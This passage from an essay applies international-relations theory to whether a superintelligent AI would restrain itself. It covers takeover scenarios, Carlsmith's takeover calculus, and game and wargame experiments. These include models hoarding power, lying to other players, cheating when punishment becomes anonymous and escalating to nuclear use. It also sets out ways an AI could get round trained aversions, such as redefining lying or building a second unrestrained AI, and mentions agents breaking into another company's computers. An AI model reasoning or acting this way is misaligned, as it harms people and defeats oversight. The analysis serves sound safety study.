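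A government might also wrongly think it was in command. Rendall and colleagues say that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might itself take the top place in the hierarchy. Before that happened, people and the AI might each fear the other's next move and have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

Each school's account of how the strong come to restrain themselves depends on conditions that would hold in some of these situations but not in others.

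| Mechanism | What it requires | One AI without rivals | Several rival AIs | A state that commands an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism: other powers balance against the strong | Opponents who can hurt it if they act together | Fails once the AI is dominant | Holds between the AIs, but protects people only if that suits one of them | Holds until the state's lead is decisive |
| Realism: the strong spare those they can use | People who are hard to replace | Holds only while people make something cheaper than machines can | The same, but people do better if they can move | Weakens as machines replace workers and soldiers |
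| Liberal institutionalism: strategic restraint | Rising enforcement costs, and promises that others can trust | Probably fails, because enforcement stays cheap | Could hold between the AIs, but probably not with people | Holds towards those whose help the state still needs |
| Constructivism: the strong need others' acceptance | Goals that people can help or hinder by judging freely | Fails unless the AI values human approval for its own sake | AIs may care what other AIs think, and not what people think | Holds while leaders need officials, allies or voters |
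| Constructivism: internalised norms | A belief that mistreating people is wrong | Depends on the AI's values | One AI that holds the belief might protect people from the others | Holds if the leaders believe it, or others who can still stop them do |

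## Could an AI be restrained by norms it learned from humans?

An AI that needed nothing from people, and could force them to do anything, might still hold back if it thought mistreating them was wrong. Constructivists think states internalise norms like this, and they can argue that an AI might too.

### Training as socialisation

Today's most capable AIs are language models. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and so learns what people say about right and wrong. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly.

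Training could socialise an AI more thoroughly than diplomacy and criticism have socialised any state. A government has to teach its norms to each new set of officials, while every copy of a model starts with the same dispositions. Developers can test a model in thousands of invented situations that tempt it to break a norm and retrain it when it does, which nobody can do to a government. They can also start before the model has settled aims, whereas a state usually has conflicting interests by the time it encounters a new norm. If the training worked, the AI wouldn't weigh the norm against what it could gain by force, so it would hold back even when using force would do it little harm.

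An AI could learn bad lessons from human writing as well as good ones, though. That writing includes Las Casas's attacks on the Spanish conquest and Equiano's on slavery, but also the Requerimiento, which Spain used to justify conquest. Most people who think conquest is wrong also eat animals, and an AI might learn from this that much less capable beings don't count for much.

There is a little evidence that models absorb the norms of the people whose writing they learn from. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack, and its literature on the subject is largely about the victims. This may not be the reason for the difference, and if it is, the result is only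 partly encouraging, because a norm that depends on the language a model reasons in is not a reliable restraint.

### Wanting the result, minding the means

In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's analysis, an AI deciding whether to try to take over the world compares what it can expect if it tries with the best it could get without trying. Carlsmith separates how much the AI values the resulting world from how it values the acts needed to get there, such as lying, hacking or killing.

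The numbers below are invented. A failed takeover is worth 0 to the AI, and leaving people in charge is worth 60, so it attempts a takeover only if the attempt is worth more than 60. The value of an attempt is the chance of success times the value of the resulting world, minus the AI's aversion to the acts involved.

| The AI | Chance of success | Value of the world it would rule | Aversion to the acts | Value of trying |
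|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched with people | 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Much stronger | 99% | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Much stronger, averse to the acts | 99% | 100 | 50 | 49 |
| The same, with a method it minds less | 99% | 100 | 10 | 89 |
| The same aversion, with a bigger prize | 99% | 200 | 50 | 148 |
| Much stronger, values human self-government | 99% | 50 | 0 | 49.5 |

The evenly matched AI holds back because it might fail, but an AI that is almost sure to win lacks this reason. An aversion of 50 to lying and killing restrains the much stronger AI too, but it could look for a method that it minds less. Its concept of lying might leave out the deceptions it needs, much as Philip II renamed conquest "pacification". It might also build a second AI without the aversion and let that one do the killing.

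A large enough gain would also outweigh any finite aversion to breaking a norm. Developers could try to train an AI never to do certain things, however much it stood to gain, but an AI with too many such limits would be of little use to them.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI danger assume an AI that could take over easily and in many ways. If an AI had only a few routes to power, fairly crude training might be enough to restrain it, because developers would only have to make it averse to those routes. This is reassuring about AIs that are not yet very strong, but a superintelligence could probably find another route whenever an aversion ruled one out.

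Caring about people would not be enough to restrain the AI either, because it could decide that they would be better off under its rule. Spain claimed to be saving souls in the Americas, and Britain annexed Lagos partly in the name of ending the slave trade. To leave people free, the AI would have to object to ruling them without their consent, or think that a world they didn't govern was worse.

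### Where the comparison with states breaks down

States learned their norms over generations from other states that could criticise, exclude or punish them, and those states still criticise them. A superintelligence would have no peers among humans. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) illustrates why this matters with the Roman dictatorship, which gave one man full authority for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator's advantage was limited and he lived among people who expected him to give up power and could make him regret keeping it. In 44 BC Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army and had defeated his rivals, became dictator for life.

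A constructivist can reply that an actor who needs constant policing hasn't internalised the norm. But we can't learn from states whether a norm would survive without critics, because no state has ever been free of them.

An AI might also state a norm without being motivated by it. If raters reward what sounds right, a model may learn what they like to hear. OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained why it was wrong to break into Hugging Face's computers. Hurd had the same difficulty in telling whether norms motivated states. Researchers who study models have an advantage over historians because they can repeat a situation thousands of times and change a single detail.

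Norms may weaken as an AI gains power. An AI is trained only while people can still correct it, so nobody can observe what it would do when they can't. Researchers can give models power only in games.

### What models do with power in games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had models from eight companies play it, up to 100 times for each version of the instructions. Most models usually split the money equally, while people in such experiments give away about 28 per cent on average. Some, including xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, often gave away more than half. Only Alibaba's Qwen leaned noticeably towards keeping more.

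These models were kinder to a powerless partner than people are, but the money was worth nothing to them. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Gemini, for instance, was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", the same currency. Most of the models were small, and newer ones have replaced them.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested lasting power with a game in which four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120. Each can take up to $30 a round, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a limit of $120, so the pool stays full if they take no more than $60 in total each round. The game ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if they leave less than $12. Each player scores a point for every $3 it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

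In other versions, one copy has more power. A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and can lie. For six of the eleven models tested, the table shows how many games out of five lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
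|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unequal power clearly undid cooperation, but this is weaker evidence about norms than it seems, because the kings who emptied the pool also hurt themselves. If everyone takes $15, each player scores 20 points a round, or 240 over the game. A king who takes everything in the first round scores 25 and ends the game. GPT-4o mini's kings did almost exactly this. Even a selfish ruler, if patient, would have preserved the pool, for the reason Olson gave.

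The kings who preserved the pool are more revealing. In the games that Borah shows in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round, then took a large share. This is what we would expect from a ruler who spares his subjects because he will need them later, since one who thought it wrong to take their share would have spared them in the last round too. However, the subjects were other copies of the same model, and a model might treat people differently.

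*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added managers and elections to a game in which six models could contribute to a common good. Once the manager's job came with a salary, every model except GPT-4o made private deals to win or keep it. Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time on its own and 100 per cent of the time when a manager could punish it, which is coercion in Hurd's terms. Models that had been honest began to cheat when punishment became anonymous. When all the players came from the same model family, the first manager they elected stayed in power indefinitely.

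Bargaining experiments give mixed results on whether AI models exploit an advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) assigned buyers and sellers strong or weak positions, and most models ignored the difference. Some conceded more when they were strong. But in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), more capable models took more from weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 when it proposed how to divide a sum with GPT-4.1 mini. A superintelligence would have this kind of advantage over people without being assigned a strong position.

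An AI's good conduct may also end suddenly as its advantage grows. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models cooperated when they valued the prize about equally, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap between their valuations became large. That gap was in what they stood to gain, not in power, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI that behaves well with a small advantage will do so with a large one.

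AI models seldom seem to grab power in ordinary work. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave them 2,800 tasks in running computer systems. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of these (1.82 per cent), and human checkers agreed in 40 of the 51. However, access to a computer system is very different from rule over people. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which put AI agents in government roles, points out that developers neither design nor evaluate existing alignment methods for models that hold institutional authority.

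### Simulated nuclear crises

Constructivists often cite the taboo against nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. If language models have absorbed any human norm about force, we might expect it to be this one. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

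In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) lead two invented nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. At the highest levels of escalation, 60 per cent of Claude's actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

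GPT-5.2 comes closest to having an internalised norm. In games without a deadline it seldom used nuclear weapons, and it lost all of them to the other models, which learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won six of eight. Even then it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities. Payne suggests that human feedback gave it a high threshold for violence instead of an absolute limit, though he can't test this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. In Carlsmith's terms, that would be a finite aversion, which a large enough loss could outweigh.

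The game's rules make these results look worse than they are. Territory generally went to the side that escalated further, so restraint was a losing strategy by design, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne adds that human restraint may be weaker than it appears, because the crises since 1945 may never have tested the taboo this severely.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the study by Jensen and colleagues. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action for a real country. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22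 per cent. GPT-5.2 seems to avoid nuclear weapons when it gives advice on a single question, and to use them when it is about to lose a long contest. The contest is artificial, but an AI trying to keep power would face something more like it than like a single request for advice.

The models' advice also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. In a sample of the explanations, the researchers found models reasoning from each state's own policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This may be good advice, but it suggests that the models were partly working out what each state would do, which requires knowing about norms but not holding them. The answers were not settled habits either, since all five agreed in only 43 per cent of cases.

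When a model plays a king or a president, its choices may reflect its predictions of how such a character behaves. It may also treat the situation as a game, in which taking everything harms nobody. None of these experiments gave a model real power over people.

### Could people judge a ruler they don't understand?

Suppose training produced a superintelligence that would govern only with people's approval. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that their approval would then lose much of its value as a check. He considers a favourable case in which the AI tries to do its job, has a limited role, such as checking whether states keep a treaty, and operates under a constitution that lets people overrule or dissolve it. In his view, theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds.

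Citizens can judge a government by its reasons only if they can understand those reasons. Engineers may learn to read an AI's reasoning, but people might still be unable to understand it. If the AI governs better because it can think in ways that people can't, it would lose that advantage by limiting itself to arguments they could follow.

People could instead judge the AI by its results, as legislators judge a central bank by comparing inflation with its target. But they would need some idea of what would have happened without the AI, and it might change the world so much that nobody could tell. It could also predict which measures people would use and influence them. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about.

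When one check on a human institution is weak, another can make up for it. A central bank may explain its decisions badly and still have to answer to legislators, who can influence who runs it. People would need to be able to evaluate a superintelligence to understand its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions, so these checks would fail together. A legal right to overrule the AI would be little use to people who couldn't tell when to use it or couldn't make the AI obey.

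Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, which already requires government that people can understand, so a critic could object that the AI was bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks mostly pass on accountability, while a secret algorithm that advises American judges on sentencing does badly on legitimacy. The tests can therefore distinguish between institutions, but someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject them.

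His argument is more convincing about subtle harms than about obvious ones. People know when they are hungry or in prison even if they don't understand their ruler, and the Cherokees could see that removal was a disaster without any special insight into American politics. People could still refuse to approve of such treatment by an AI, provided that refusing was safe and the AI hadn't shaped their opinions. They would be much worse at judging policies whose effects took decades to appear, or at noticing how the AI had won their approval. They might consent to a superintelligence without the fear that Vitoria saw in the Americas, but with just as little understanding of what they were agreeing to.

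Training has the same weakness, because it relies on people to recognise good conduct. Once a model's plans are too complicated for its raters to evaluate, their ratings train it to produce plans that look right to them. Developers would then have to rely on the norms the model had already learned, or use other AIs to judge its plans.
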